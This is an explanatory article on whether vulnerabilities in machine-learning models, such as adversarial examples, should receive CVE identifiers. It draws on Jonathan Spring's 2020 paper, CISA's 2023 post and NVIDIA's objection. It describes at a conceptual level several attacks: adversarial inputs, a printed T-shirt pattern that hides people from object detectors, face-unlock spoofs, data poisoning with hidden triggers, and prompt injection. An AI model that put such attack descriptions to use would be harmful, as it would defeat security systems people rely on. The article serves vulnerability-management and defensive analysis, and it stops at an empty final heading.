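# Jonathan Spring on whether flaws in AI models should get CVE identifiers

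## Who Jonathan Spring is and what a CVE identifier does

CVE identifiers (CVE IDs) are public serial numbers for known software vulnerabilities, named after the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, which began in 1999. Each one, such as CVE-2017-9788, refers to a single flaw in a product, so that researchers, manufacturers and system administrators can be sure they are discussing the same one. Jonathan Spring, a cybersecurity specialist who has worked at Carnegie Mellon University and for the US government, has asked with several co-authors whether flaws in machine-learning systems should also get CVE IDs.

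In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues treated giving CVE identifiers to flaws in AI models as a thought experiment and made no firm recommendation either way. In a 2023 post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring wrote that AI engineers "must institute vulnerability identifiers" like CVE IDs.

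Spring has a doctorate in computer science from University College London and spent over a decade in the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). The division's coordination centre, CERT/CC, receives vulnerability reports, contacts the people who can fix the product, and publishes notes on what it learns. A biography beside the abstract of *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* gives his start date as 2009 and describes him as a senior member of the technical staff. His entry in The Org, an online staff directory, instead gives August 2010 and lists his move to CISA in November 2022.

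Spring signed the 2023 post as Senior Technical Advisor at CISA. CISA's undated biography, *Dr. Jonathan “Jono” Spring*, gives his title as Senior Technical Advisor for Security at Scale and places him in the Vulnerability Management Office. The latest dated evidence that he worked at CISA is from May 2025. That month, Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, proposed a way to estimate the chance that attackers have already used a given vulnerability, and SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Exploitation Probability Metric Proposed by NIST, CISA Researchers* described Spring as "of CISA". He probably still held the job in 2026, though that is an inference from these records.

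### From a bug report to a patch

CVE-2017-9788 identifies a flaw in Apache, a program that many websites use to serve their pages. The person who finds such a flaw is perhaps an outside researcher or one of the maker's own engineers. Under the usual practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder first tells those who can repair the software, sometimes through an intermediary such as CERT/CC. The public learns of the flaw after the maker has had a chance to prepare a patch.

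A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation with the right to assign CVE IDs for a stated range of products, then gives the bug its number. Large manufacturers run teams for this work. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) points to those at Siemens, Microsoft and Red Hat, which handle reports about their own products. CERT/CC is also a CNA, with a scope that follows from its work as a coordinator. The CVE program has no strict definition of a vulnerability and leaves most of that judgement to the CNAs. The number stays "reserved" until the CNA publishes a record with a short description and links to further reports. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a severity score and a list of affected products as optional additions.

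The record also appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) within a few hours of publication, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database. NVD analysts have traditionally added the type of weakness, a machine-readable list of affected products, and a severity score. The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In the version current in 2020, four of the eight basic questions concern how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something first. The other four concern the damage, including whether it spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Scorers can disagree. For CVE-2023-7063, the security firm Wordfence and the NVD gave different answers on user interaction and so arrived at different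 severity levels.

The last steps happen inside the organisation that uses the software. A scanner probes a web server and detects that it runs Apache version 2.2.31. A simple lookup then shows that CVE-2017-9788 affects this version, and the administrator installs a newer one. Much of the system's appeal is that this works without anyone in the organisation having to understand the bug.

Most scanners look up CVEs in NIST's database, the NVD, rather than the CVE program's own feed, as *Never Emitted* (2026) notes. This dependence became visible when NIST fell behind in 2024. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would stop trying to analyse every record. It had analysed nearly 42,000 in 2025, its highest total, but submissions were growing faster. All published CVEs still enter the database, but NIST promptly analyses only those that meet certain criteria. A CVE ID therefore no longer guarantees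 that NIST will promptly supply the product list that scanners need for an automatic match.

The CVE program assigned about 1,500 identifiers in its first year and had about 140,000 entries in August 2020, when Spring and his co-authors were writing. By April 2026 it had 327,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The number of CNAs rose from about 120 in 2020 to 543 on 26 August 2026. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the program with funding from its sole sponsor, CISA, the agency that made the 2023 call for identifiers.

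Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary CNA status, which lets them assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models find in certain software. This arrangement doesn't address Spring's question, which is about flaws in the AI models themselves.

### Why the number has force

CVE IDs have legal power only because other institutions built on them, and Spring and colleagues trace how this happened in the US government. The NVD accepts only entries with a CVE ID. NIST, which runs the NVD, also writes the information-security standards for federal civilian agencies. When a government rule requires an agency to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD", so agencies have to patch only vulnerabilities with a CVE ID.

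Spring and colleagues offer this as a description of practice and cite no rule for the reading of "known". A more recent rule makes the dependence explicit. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets out how federal agencies must rank their security updates. One of its four tests is whether a vulnerability appears in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited, and the directive identifies each vulnerability by CVE ID, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains. The other three are whether the affected machine is exposed to the public, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. Deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, and some low-risk vulnerabilities can wait until the next major upgrade, so an identifier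 gets a flaw ranked but does not necessarily make it urgent.

Private companies also depend on CVE IDs. *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026) notes that most commercial scanners refer to CVE, as do compliance schemes such as PCI-DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards. Spring and colleagues argue that, in practice, security teams work through lists of CVE IDs more than through vulnerabilities themselves. They make an exception for website owners, who often deal with insecure settings under other labels. A flaw without a CVE ID can be just as dangerous as one that has an ID, but routine scans and deadlines will tend not to cover it.

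### Two scales for placing a flaw

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, whether or not that policy is written down. These can include bad settings, design decisions and changes in a product's surroundings, as well as programming mistakes. Spring and colleagues classify them on two independent scales.

Security flaws can be labelled at different levels of specificity. The narrowest label is for an instance, such as one particular server running the vulnerable version of Apache. A CVE ID is broader and identifies the vulnerability in the product, which may have thousands of instances. Categories are broader still, such as those in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to security problems. "Buffer overflow" is a CWE category, and any number of CVE IDs can be examples of it.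 A CWE entry helps programmers avoid a kind of mistake, but an administrator can't use it to work out which machine to patch.

The other scale measures how abstract the vulnerable thing is:

| Level | Where the fault lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | In how someone set up one system | A Linux machine on which any user can alter the main program directory |
| Implementation | In the code of a product | A buffer overflow in TensorFlow (CVE-2018-10055) |
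| Protocol | In the agreed rules by which devices communicate | A flaw in Bluetooth (CVE-2019-9506) |
| Algorithm | In the underlying mathematical procedure | Collisions in MD5 (CVE-2004-2761) |

Faults pass down this scale, so if a protocol is insecure by design, every product that follows it faithfully is insecure too. When there is no safe way to use the protocol, the program gives the whole group one CVE ID. An algorithm can also pass on its weakness. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, but an attacker can construct two different files with the same fingerprint, so any system that relies on MD5 to tell files apart inherits the problem.

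CVE IDs work best for implementation flaws, which affect specific versions of specific software. Configuration mistakes, such as wrong file permissions, often don't get one. Flaws in algorithms are rare. Spring and colleagues date the last one before their paper to about 2008, when collision attacks on MD5 became practical, so people who manage vulnerabilities have had little practice with them.

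The existing CVE system already covers much of AI security, including flaws in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building machine-learning software. CVE-2018-10055, for example, is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker may be able to use it to crash the program or take it over. The flaw is in the implementation of a named product with numbered versions, and the developers can correct the code and release a new version. Using TensorFlow for AI doesn't change any of these steps.

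### Adversarial examples, model objects and mitigations

The dispute is about faults in what a machine-learning system has learned. The standard case is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to calculate a score for each possible label, then picks the label with the highest score. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how each pixel affects the scores and change many pixels slightly to favour a wrong label. The picture may look unchanged to a person.

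A copy of the model makes the attack easier, but attackers often don't need one. Sending the model inputs and observing its answers can be enough, and in special cases an attacker can reconstruct the whole model from those answers. Spring and colleagues cite a tracker that had counted more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014, so the weakness was well known among researchers.

Much of that research assumed that an attacker can make only small changes to an input, because this limit makes the mathematics manageable. Spring and colleagues doubt that the limit applies to real intruders, since on most computers someone with permission to alter a file can alter all of it. Physical attacks are closer to what a security team might face. Lai and Spring mention inputs that make cars drive incorrectly on a road course and others that hide objects from security-camera software.

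Whether such an error counts as a vulnerability depends on where the model is used. Mislabelling a holiday photograph doesn't violate anyone's security policy, but misreading a stop sign can cause a crash. Spring and colleagues use an analogy from Allen Householder, one of the paper's authors, that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before there were aeroplanes. Similarly, stickers on stop signs became a machine-learning problem only when self-driving cars arrived, though the model file may be the same before and after.

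Spring and colleagues call that file a model object. Engineers make one by running a training algorithm on data. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers are good enough, and the engineers save the result. A model object can have a version, and other people can download it and build it into their own products, much as they would a software library. The algorithm is a procedure that can produce many different model objects. A working product also has other parts, such as cameras, programs that prepare the data and monitoring tools, and each can have its own vulnerabilities.

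The available remedies also differ. A fix removes the vulnerability, as when an administrator patches the faulty code or retires the system. A mitigation leaves the vulnerability in place but makes it harder to exploit or limits the harm. SMB, a protocol for sharing files between computers, has had serious vulnerabilities, and administrators commonly mitigate these by making SMB reachable only from a trusted local network, so that outsiders cannot reach the vulnerable code. Spring and colleagues knew of no general fix for adversarial examples in 2020, which left mitigations such as filtering the inputs or having a person check the results.

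The TensorFlow overflow has an obvious place on the two scales, but an adversarial example has several possible ones. If the fault lies in the training algorithm, a single CVE ID could cover every model trained with it, but if it lies in the model object, each vulnerable model might need its own ID, and there are far more models than algorithms. The CWE catalogue already has a category, CWE-1039, for automated recognition systems that fail to detect or handle adversarial changes to their inputs. But a category doesn't give a scanner a product version to look for or set a patching deadline.

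## The 2020 tests: a training algorithm and a T-shirt that fools cameras

Spring and colleagues imagined a CVE ID for a flaw in a training algorithm, then one for flaws in particular trained models, and traced how a security team would handle each, from discovery to response. The first case was partly real, because on 19 March 2020 CERT/CC had published a warning, VU#425163, about neural networks trained by gradient descent. Three of the paper's four authors (Householder, Spring and VanHoudnos) wrote the warning with Oren Wright. The warning has CERT/CC's own serial number but no CVE ID.

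### The warning about gradient descent

Gradient descent is the usual way to adjust a neural network's internal numbers during training. The training software measures the network's error on examples with known answers, calculates how a small change in each number would affect that error, and shifts all the numbers slightly to reduce it. Engineers settle for numbers that work well enough, because finding the best ones usually takes too much computation.

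The warning includes a formal claim. Let x be an input, such as the pixel values of a picture, and let f(θ̂, x) be the label that the network gives it, where θ̂ stands for the numbers that training produced. According to CERT/CC, it is possible to find a second input x′ such that:

- the difference between x and x′ is smaller than some arbitrary ε, and
- f(θ̂, x) = y but f(θ̂, x′) = y′, where y′ is an arbitrarily different label.

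The claim makes sense if ε is a small limit chosen in advance, such as a change too slight for a person to notice. "Arbitrary" can't mean "as small as you like" here, because a neural network's scores normally change continuously with its input. When one label is clearly ahead, a small enough change will leave it ahead.

In CERT/CC's examples, someone who picks the audio clip can make speech recognition produce any transcript, and someone wearing specially made glasses can make face recognition report a chosen person. In another example, from March 2019, researchers used stickers on a closed road course to make a Tesla change lanes. Glasses and stickers are visible, so they fit the warning's plainer claim, that an attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it, better than they fit the formula. The known attacks took between seconds and weeks of computing time on ordinary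 machines.

No practical solution was known, so CERT/CC recommended adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data. This makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee safety, so CERT/CC also advised putting the usual layers of security around the model. It notified no vendors, because the warning was generic.

### One ID under the rules of 2020

CERT/CC is a CNA, so it could have assigned a CVE ID itself. Spring and colleagues checked whether version 3.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* would have justified doing so.

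Spring and colleagues first considered whether the flaw was a vulnerability. Under rule 7.1.1, CNAs must treat something as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. Gradient descent has no obvious owner. MD5, a fingerprinting algorithm that has a CVE ID, at least has a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body that can stand in for a vendor. The basic method of training neural networks dates to the late 1980s, and its inventors don't fit the role of maintainer well. The team didn't think this ruled out an ID, since abandoned software can have vulnerabilities too.

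Rule 7.1.2 was more promising. Under it, a CNA should recognise a vulnerability if an issue violates a product's security policy, and a classifier's policy might be an acceptable error rate. If a company accepts a face-recognition system because it rarely confuses two people, an attacker who can cause such confusion at will has broken the policy, even if the system still performs well on ordinary photographs. Rule 7.1.3 lets a CNA recognise a vulnerability that has a negative impact, and some systems trained by gradient descent would surely suffer one. Spring and colleagues based their argument on these two rules and the CNA's discretion.

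The next step was to decide how many IDs to assign. Under Rule 7.2.5, products that share an unsafe protocol get a single ID. But if a shared specification or function can be used securely, each product that fails to do so gets its own ID.

Floating-point arithmetic, the standard way for computers to handle fractions, has known rounding errors, but programmers can use known methods to handle them safely. A program that mishandles them can therefore get its own ID, as happened with CVE-2006-6499. But Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that a single ID should cover every affected system, as with MD5.

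This is the weakest step in their argument. The single ID applies when no secure option exists, but they had shown only that nobody knew of one. When a CNA is uncertain, the same rule recommends separate IDs. Keeping a model away from untrusted inputs might also count as a secure way to use gradient descent, in which case each product that fails to do so would get its own ID.

The remaining checks were easier. The warning fell within CERT/CC's scope as a coordinator and was already public. Gradient descent is publicly available and runs on systems that customers control. Rule 7.4.8 discourages CNAs from weighing factors outside the rules. Spring and colleagues treated this advice as a requirement and concluded that VU#425163 seemed to deserve a CVE ID.

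Their test didn't cover the requirements for the published record, which must name an affected product and version. These fields were also hard to fill in for MD5. CIRCL's *CVE-2004-2761 (GCVE-0-2004-2761)* (2009), a copy of the record hosted by a Luxembourg security centre, lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a". INCIBE's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists MD5 as a product of the IETF, a standards body, but gradient descent has no such body to list.

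### Why some analysts preferred a category

When the authors discussed the result with CERT/CC's analysts, several people thought a category of weakness, such as a CWE entry, would suit the flaw better than a CVE ID. The lack of an owner was a recurring concern. They also pointed out that some models are much more exposed to attackers than others, so a product's use of gradient descent doesn't prove anyone can exploit it.

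The third concern was practical, since a CVE ID often brings a patching deadline but the only known remedy here was to add layers of protection. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution to the MD5 flaw either, but it could tell people to stop using the algorithm, and NVD's *CVE-2004-2761 Detail* notes that the companies issuing website certificates were quickly replacing it with SHA-1. Spring and colleagues had no comparable substitute for gradient descent.

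A flaw can have both a category and an ID, though. The MD5 record now has both, since CISA has tagged it with CWE-328, "Use of Weak Hash". For adversarial examples, the matching category is CWE-1039. MITRE's *CWE-1039* classes it as a very abstract weakness and allows its use for real vulnerabilities only with careful review. CVELogic's *CWE-1039*, a page from a vulnerability tracker, lists only three CVE records with that label.

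Spring and colleagues left the disagreement open. They couldn't say whether the rules should change or the analysts' intuitions should.

### What the current rules would change

The CVE Program rewrote the rules in 2024, and version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) contain an explicit definition of a vulnerability, the second half of which matches CERT/CC's wording about violations of a security policy. Several other provisions favour an ID for gradient descent:

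- A CNA can't base its decision solely on the type of technology, with AI and machine learning among the named examples.
- CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix is available.
- If a CNA can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should lean towards assigning an ID, so that people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue.

The first of these was already in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). Notes from a workshop that October list it among the three biggest changes, with the comment "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" (CVE Program, 2024).

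The analysts could no longer cite the lack of a fix as a reason to withhold an ID, although organisations with patching deadlines would still have nothing to install. The choice between one ID and many works as it did in 2020. A record must still name at least one affected product, which is still the most awkward requirement for an algorithm that no one owns. The current rules don't exclude algorithms in principle, since they cite the MD5 identifier as an example of a vulnerability that emerged as computers grew more powerful.

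The CVE program has turned its attention to other kinds of flaws. Undated minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft guide to AI flaws by the program's AI working group. The guide concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, and on bugs in how software loads model files. The group thought that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

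### A severity score of 10.0

An ID usually leads to a severity score, so Spring and colleagues worked out the score the gradient-descent flaw would get under CVSS 3.1. Scorers are supposed to consider the "reasonable worst case". The authors' answers to the eight basic questions appear below, with their weights in the standard formula.

| Question | Answer | Reason | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | An attacker can force the error remotely | 0.85 |
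| Attack complexity | Low | Software can automate the attack | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | Some systems accept inputs from anyone | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | The victim doesn't have to do anything | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | The error affects the car or robot that contains the model | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | None | The authors set this aside | 0 |
| Integrity | High | The model gives a wrong answer | 0.56 |
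| Availability | High | The car could crash | 0.56 |

The first four weights give the ease of attack:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The last three combine into a single measure of damage:

1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.806

Because the scope has changed, the formula converts this into an impact score as follows:

7.52 × (0.806 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.806 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 5.76

Adding the two scores and multiplying by 1.08 gives 10.42, which the formula caps at 10.0. Even with the scope unchanged, the result would be 9.1, still in the "critical" range.

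The flaw got the maximum score even though it didn't expose confidential data, which seemed out of line with other vulnerabilities. Spring and colleagues considered whether the flaw was that bad but suspected that the scoring system, CVSS, was at fault. An algorithm has so many uses that it's hard to choose a reasonable worst case, and even harmless uses would get the same score as the car. People who work with medical devices, robots and industrial controls had already complained that CVSS suited them badly.

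MD5's scores support this suspicion. INCIBE lists a medium 5.0 under an older version of CVSS, but CIRCL's copy of the record includes a critical 9.8 from CISA, in an entry updated in May 2026. Part of the gap comes from the change in CVSS version, but the scorers also had to decide what an attacker could do with a weakness that many products share.

### CVE-tee

In their second test, Spring and colleagues assigned the ID to the trained model instead of the algorithm. They used a study by Xu and colleagues, who had designed a T-shirt pattern that could hide its wearer from two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. These programs draw boxes around the people and objects in an image. Both had been trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled pictures. Spring and colleagues named the imaginary ID "CVE-tee".

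Xu and colleagues hadn't released their code or specified exactly which model files they attacked. From the description, Spring and colleagues inferred that at least two popular downloads were vulnerable: the version of Faster R-CNN in the torchvision library and the version of YOLOv2 in the darknet framework. Unlike gradient descent, these models are easy to name in a CVE record, because they have publishers and versions and last long enough to track. The YOLOv2 models had been available since 2016.

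CERT/CC can also give more useful advice when the target is narrower. For gradient descent in general, it could only list places to intervene, such as the camera, the software that prepares the images or the tools that monitor the results. Against the T-shirt, a site could require uniforms and have people enforce the rule. It could also switch to infrared cameras and train the detectors on infrared images, because a pattern of heat is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

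The drawback is that there would be many more things to track. Faster R-CNN's creators released it first in MATLAB, a mathematical programming language, and later in Python. Other programmers then made versions for several machine-learning libraries, each of which could come with its own trained files. Somebody would have to decide which of these were similar enough to share an ID. Even CVE-tee might have needed splitting, because the 2020 rules required separate IDs for products that don't share the affected code, and Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 are different designs.

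Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred CVE IDs a year for models, compared with about 20,000 CVE IDs of all kinds in 2019, but they give no calculation for this estimate. They also believed that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, which would leave every released machine-learning system with an open CVE ID. The estimate is consistent with that belief only if CNAs limited themselves to popular, long-lived models. Most of the model IDs would probably also get critical scores, for the same reason that gradient descent did.

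Researchers might also stop publishing their models if they saw a CVE ID as a black mark, especially when nobody could tell them which line of code to change. This was a prediction, and Spring and colleagues offered no evidence that it had happened. They thought the two groups could learn to work together, as security teams and makers of medical devices had begun to do.

The current CNA rules might exclude CVE-tee. Under those rules, CNAs should not normally treat bypassing "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or an implementation of it has a specific flaw. The rule mentions detection alongside techniques that block exploits, so its drafters probably had security tools in mind. If it also covers object detectors, supporters of CVE-tee would have to show that a printed shirt reveals more than ordinary imperfection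 in the detector.

### Face ID already had an ID

A flaw in a trained model may have received a CVE ID in 2019. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) describes CVE-2019-8760, which let a 3D model built to look like an iPhone's owner pass Face ID, the phone's face-recognition lock. A researcher at Ant-Financial found the problem, and Apple addressed it "by improving Face ID machine learning models".

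This case avoids most of CVE-tee's difficulties. Apple owns the software, and the models' purpose is security, so letting in a fake face plainly violates the policy. The ID also doesn't depend on anyone tracking the model file. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019) lists the affected product as the iPhone operating system before version 13, so an administrator can check an ordinary version number and install an update. But Apple didn't explain what it had changed, and an outsider can't tell whether the new models resist fake heads in general or mainly the kind the researcher built.

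The flaw's severity score is only 6.8, or medium. The attack requires physical access to the phone, according to Tenable's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019). The answers to the other seven scoring questions are the same as in CISA's 9.8 for MD5, so this requirement accounts for the whole difference. Flaws in models therefore needn't all score as critical, at least when a model has one known use.

In a later example, OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a flaw that let an attacker with local access fool Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in to Windows by face or fingerprint. The record assigns the flaw to CWE-1039. Here too, the ID is for a commercial product with a security function. Neither case settles what to do about a free object detector that other people build into their own systems.

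### Whom to warn, and when

Coordinated disclosure gives a vendor time to prepare a fix, but machine-learning researchers tend to publish attacks without telling the people who build or use the affected systems. This is a problem whether the CVE ID belongs to an algorithm or a model. Spring and colleagues imagined someone discovering a flaw in an algorithm, posting it on the preprint site arXiv and getting it a CVE ID, all overnight. The makers of a widely used product could first learn of the vulnerability after it was public.

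They thought these habits would almost certainly conflict, but wouldn't predict how the conflict would end. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly and might refuse to wait. OpenAI had set some precedent for caution by releasing its GPT-2 language model in stages over about six months.

Even a patient researcher might not know whom to warn, because no public list showed which products used which algorithms or models. Companies might resist making one, arguing that their choice was a trade secret. Security teams would also struggle to find affected systems. A scanner can identify a version of Apache, but it probably couldn't tell how a model inside a closed product was trained, so staff would have to keep records by hand. Spring and colleagues acknowledged that the IDs might have no practical effect because nobody would match them to running systems.

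### A shared vocabulary

The authors described the changes as "simultaneously minor and revolutionary". The rules could stay as they were, and problems with scoring and tracking already existed elsewhere, but any IDs would stay open for an unknown length of time. The authors made no firm recommendation.

They were mainly interested in communication. They borrowed the idea of a "trading zone", a place where groups with different cultures exchange things that both value, and thought CVE IDs could be useful there because both sides could recognise and use them. Machine-learning researchers and security staff sometimes use the same words differently. To a researcher, a "threat model" is a mathematical assumption about what an attacker can do, while a security team bases its threat model on investigating what attackers have done or could really do.

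Earlier efforts had mostly taught researchers' terms to the people who run systems. Researchers would probably have found a CVE ID for gradient descent confusing, since they had known about the problem for years. To make sense of it, they would have had to learn how security teams decide what is affected, how urgent the problem is and who should act. Spring and colleagues hoped conversations between the two groups would build enough trust for them to start coordinating, so that fixes would reach users sooner once somebody found them.

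## The CISA position and the objection that model flaws cannot be patched

Spring returned to the subject in 2023 as an adviser at CISA, in the post written with Christine Lai, the agency's AI Security Lead. Lai and Spring argue that AI is a type of software, so its makers should follow the security practices expected of other software makers. Under this approach, which CISA calls Secure by Design, manufacturers treat their customers' security as a core requirement from the first idea to the end of the product's life, and the product is safe to use without extra settings or cost.

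### What Lai and Spring ask for

The sentence about identifiers is part of a list of ordinary practices that the authors think AI engineers have neglected. They say programs that open model files should guard against hidden code, and programmers should write them in memory-safe languages, which prevent mistakes such as the buffer overflow in TensorFlow. Engineers "must institute" identifiers like CVE IDs. Software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components of a product, should include models and the data they depend on.

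In that setting, the demand may be modest. Ordinary bugs in AI software could already get CVE IDs in 2020, and Spring and colleagues saw no difficulty with them. If Lai and Spring only meant that AI companies should use the system for such bugs, they were asking those companies to follow an existing practice more closely. Their wording, "like" CVE IDs, could also cover a separate numbering scheme.

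Lai and Spring mention forced misclassification only in the next paragraph, as an example of the AI-specific problems that would remain after engineers had adopted the standard practices. They don't say whether such a flaw should get an identifier. They compare it with CWE-20, the category for improper input validation, and with ways of evading network intrusion detection, and consider these problems similar in concept but different in practice. They don't explain the difference, but one is that a web form can reject a date that contains letters, whereas an adversarial photograph is a valid photograph, so no simple rule will catch it.

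The comparison doesn't settle whether model flaws should get CVE IDs. CWE-20 is a category, and many individual flaws in it have CVE IDs. Lai and Spring don't mention CWE-1039, the category that specifically covers adversarial inputs.

They also rank these flaws below ordinary ones. An attacker can change a model's output by breaking into the computer that runs it, so attacks on the model itself matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. For models that leak their training data, they suggest restricting access to the model as tightly as to the data. This limits the harm from a flaw that nobody expects to patch, and it doesn't require an identifier.

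Lai and Spring therefore hold that models are software and belong in SBOMs, but they leave open whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can have a vulnerability of their own. If they can, SBOMs would be useful, because one of the worries in 2020 was that nobody could match a model's ID to the products that contained the model. Lai and Spring asked for part of what model IDs would need, without clearly asking for the IDs.

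Spring made the same general argument at a NIST workshop in January 2024. A slide in Spring and Stanley's *CISA Presentation for NIST Secure Software Development Workshop for Generative AI* (2024) is headed "Generative AI is Software". NIST was updating its secure development guidance to cover generative AI, and Spring and Stanley wanted the changes to carry over to the form on which the government's software suppliers declare that they follow secure practices. The slides don't mention CVE IDs.

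### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* is a detailed argument against giving IDs to model weights. A model, on this view, is a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework loads it and an application sends it inputs. Attackers exploit mistakes in that surrounding code, so the code should get the CVE ID. NVIDIA sorts most proposals for model CVEs into three categories:

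- **Application and framework flaws**, such as careless handling of user sessions. These can get ordinary CVE IDs.
- **Supply-chain problems**, such as tampering with a model or its training data before delivery. NVIDIA thinks checks on where files come from are a better way to track these.
- **Statistical behaviours**, such as memorising training data, bias and susceptibility to adversarial inputs. NVIDIA regards these as inherent properties that application designers have to work around.

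NVIDIA proposes two tests for any remaining case. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to the model that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA says the answer to both is almost always no.

The post supports this with an analogy to blind SQL injection, an attack on websites that pass a visitor's text into a database query. By wording the text as a series of yes-or-no questions, an attacker can extract secret data one bit at a time. The database processes every query correctly, and the flaw is in the website that passes the text on. NVIDIA sees adversarial inputs the same way, because the model works as trained and the application fails to screen its inputs. Similarly, if someone copies a model by sending it unlimited queries, the service should have limited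 the queries or returned less detailed answers.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can train an image classifier to give a wrong label whenever a hidden trigger appears. The resulting model file has a reproducible defect that other models don't share. NVIDIA accepts that such a file may deserve a CVE ID, although it thinks supply-chain checks are often a better answer.

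A security team that receives a CVE ID expects to learn which version to remove and what to do instead. If the entry records only that attackers can fool a model, the team can do little with it, because attackers could fool a replacement model too. Thousands of such entries would take time away from bugs that the team could fix.

NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in whether model flaws get CVE IDs. It publishes AI models, and its rule would keep most CVE IDs off them and leave application builders responsible for attacks. But NVIDIA also makes frameworks, and the rule does assign IDs to flaws in those, so its interests are mixed.

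### Whether the model is working as designed

The intended-function test depends on how the function is described. A detector meant to apply its parameters to an image fails only if the computer malfunctions, but one meant to find people also fails when a printed shirt hides someone. A customer who buys a security camera surely wants it to find people. MD5 has a CVE ID even though it does exactly what its specification requires.

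The database analogy is also weak because web developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping a visitor's text separate from the commands in a query, while application developers have no comparable way to recognise every adversarial input. Moving the ID from the model to the application changes who has to respond, but it doesn't give them a better remedy.

Apple's Face ID flaw only partly fits NVIDIA's rule. The CVE ID is for the operating system, as NVIDIA would prefer, but Apple fixed the flaw by changing the models, so at least part of the problem was in what the models had learned.

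### Responding without a patch

In 2020, Spring and colleagues had considered the lack of a fix and pointed out that security teams regularly use mitigations when a patch is unavailable or impractical. They knew of no public discussion of how to build a system that isolates a learning algorithm from attackers, but they thought CVE IDs might help owners keep track of the workarounds each system needed. Isolation won't suit every system, because some, such as malware detectors, have to examine files that attackers have written.

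They also imagined a worse outcome, in which everyone knew exactly which systems were vulnerable and could do nothing about it. They called this "a bit overly dramatic", because an owner can still decide whether a system is worth the risk. An owner who finds more vulnerable systems than expected can add protections or retire some of them. They thought this might be the best response available until researchers found better fixes.

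These replies are convincing on the narrow question of patches. A shop that learns its cameras miss people in a certain shirt can post a guard at the door, even if the detector's publisher never changes the model. The lack of a patch is therefore a weak reason to refuse an ID, and the current CNA rules reflect this. It is harder to say whether the owner would learn anything new from the ID.

### An ID that every model would carry

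Spring and colleagues thought that open CVE IDs on every released model were "not necessarily a negative thing", because the IDs would serve as a warning to think carefully before using models where security was at stake.

This isn't a persuasive defence of one ID for all models. A label helps people choose between products only if some products lack it. If every object detector carries the same ID, the ID doesn't help a buyer choose between them, and an owner who has already read the warning gains little from seeing it again. A general notice such as VU#425163 can give the same warning without triggering patching deadlines for each product.

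An ID for a particular attack is more informative. Attackers may be able to fool every model somehow, but the same shirt won't necessarily fool them all. Most large programs contain undiscovered bugs, and people still number the known ones. Owners would learn from CVE-tee that certain detectors miss people who wear a published pattern, and a retrained version might detect them. In that case, the answer to NVIDIA's specificity test could be yes.

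But an attacker whose shirt pattern stops working can design another. If every new pattern counts as a new vulnerability, a single model could receive IDs indefinitely. If all the patterns count as ways of exploiting one vulnerability, the result is again an ID that every model would carry. In September 2026 the CVE Board reaffirmed that independently identifiable vulnerabilities should get separate IDs, and asked for a draft changing the relevant "should" in the rules to "must". With ordinary bugs, separate repairs are good evidence of separate vulnerabilities. Retraining gives less clear evidence, because it might stop several patterns at once, or stop one and miss a close copy.

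### What NIST's proof shows

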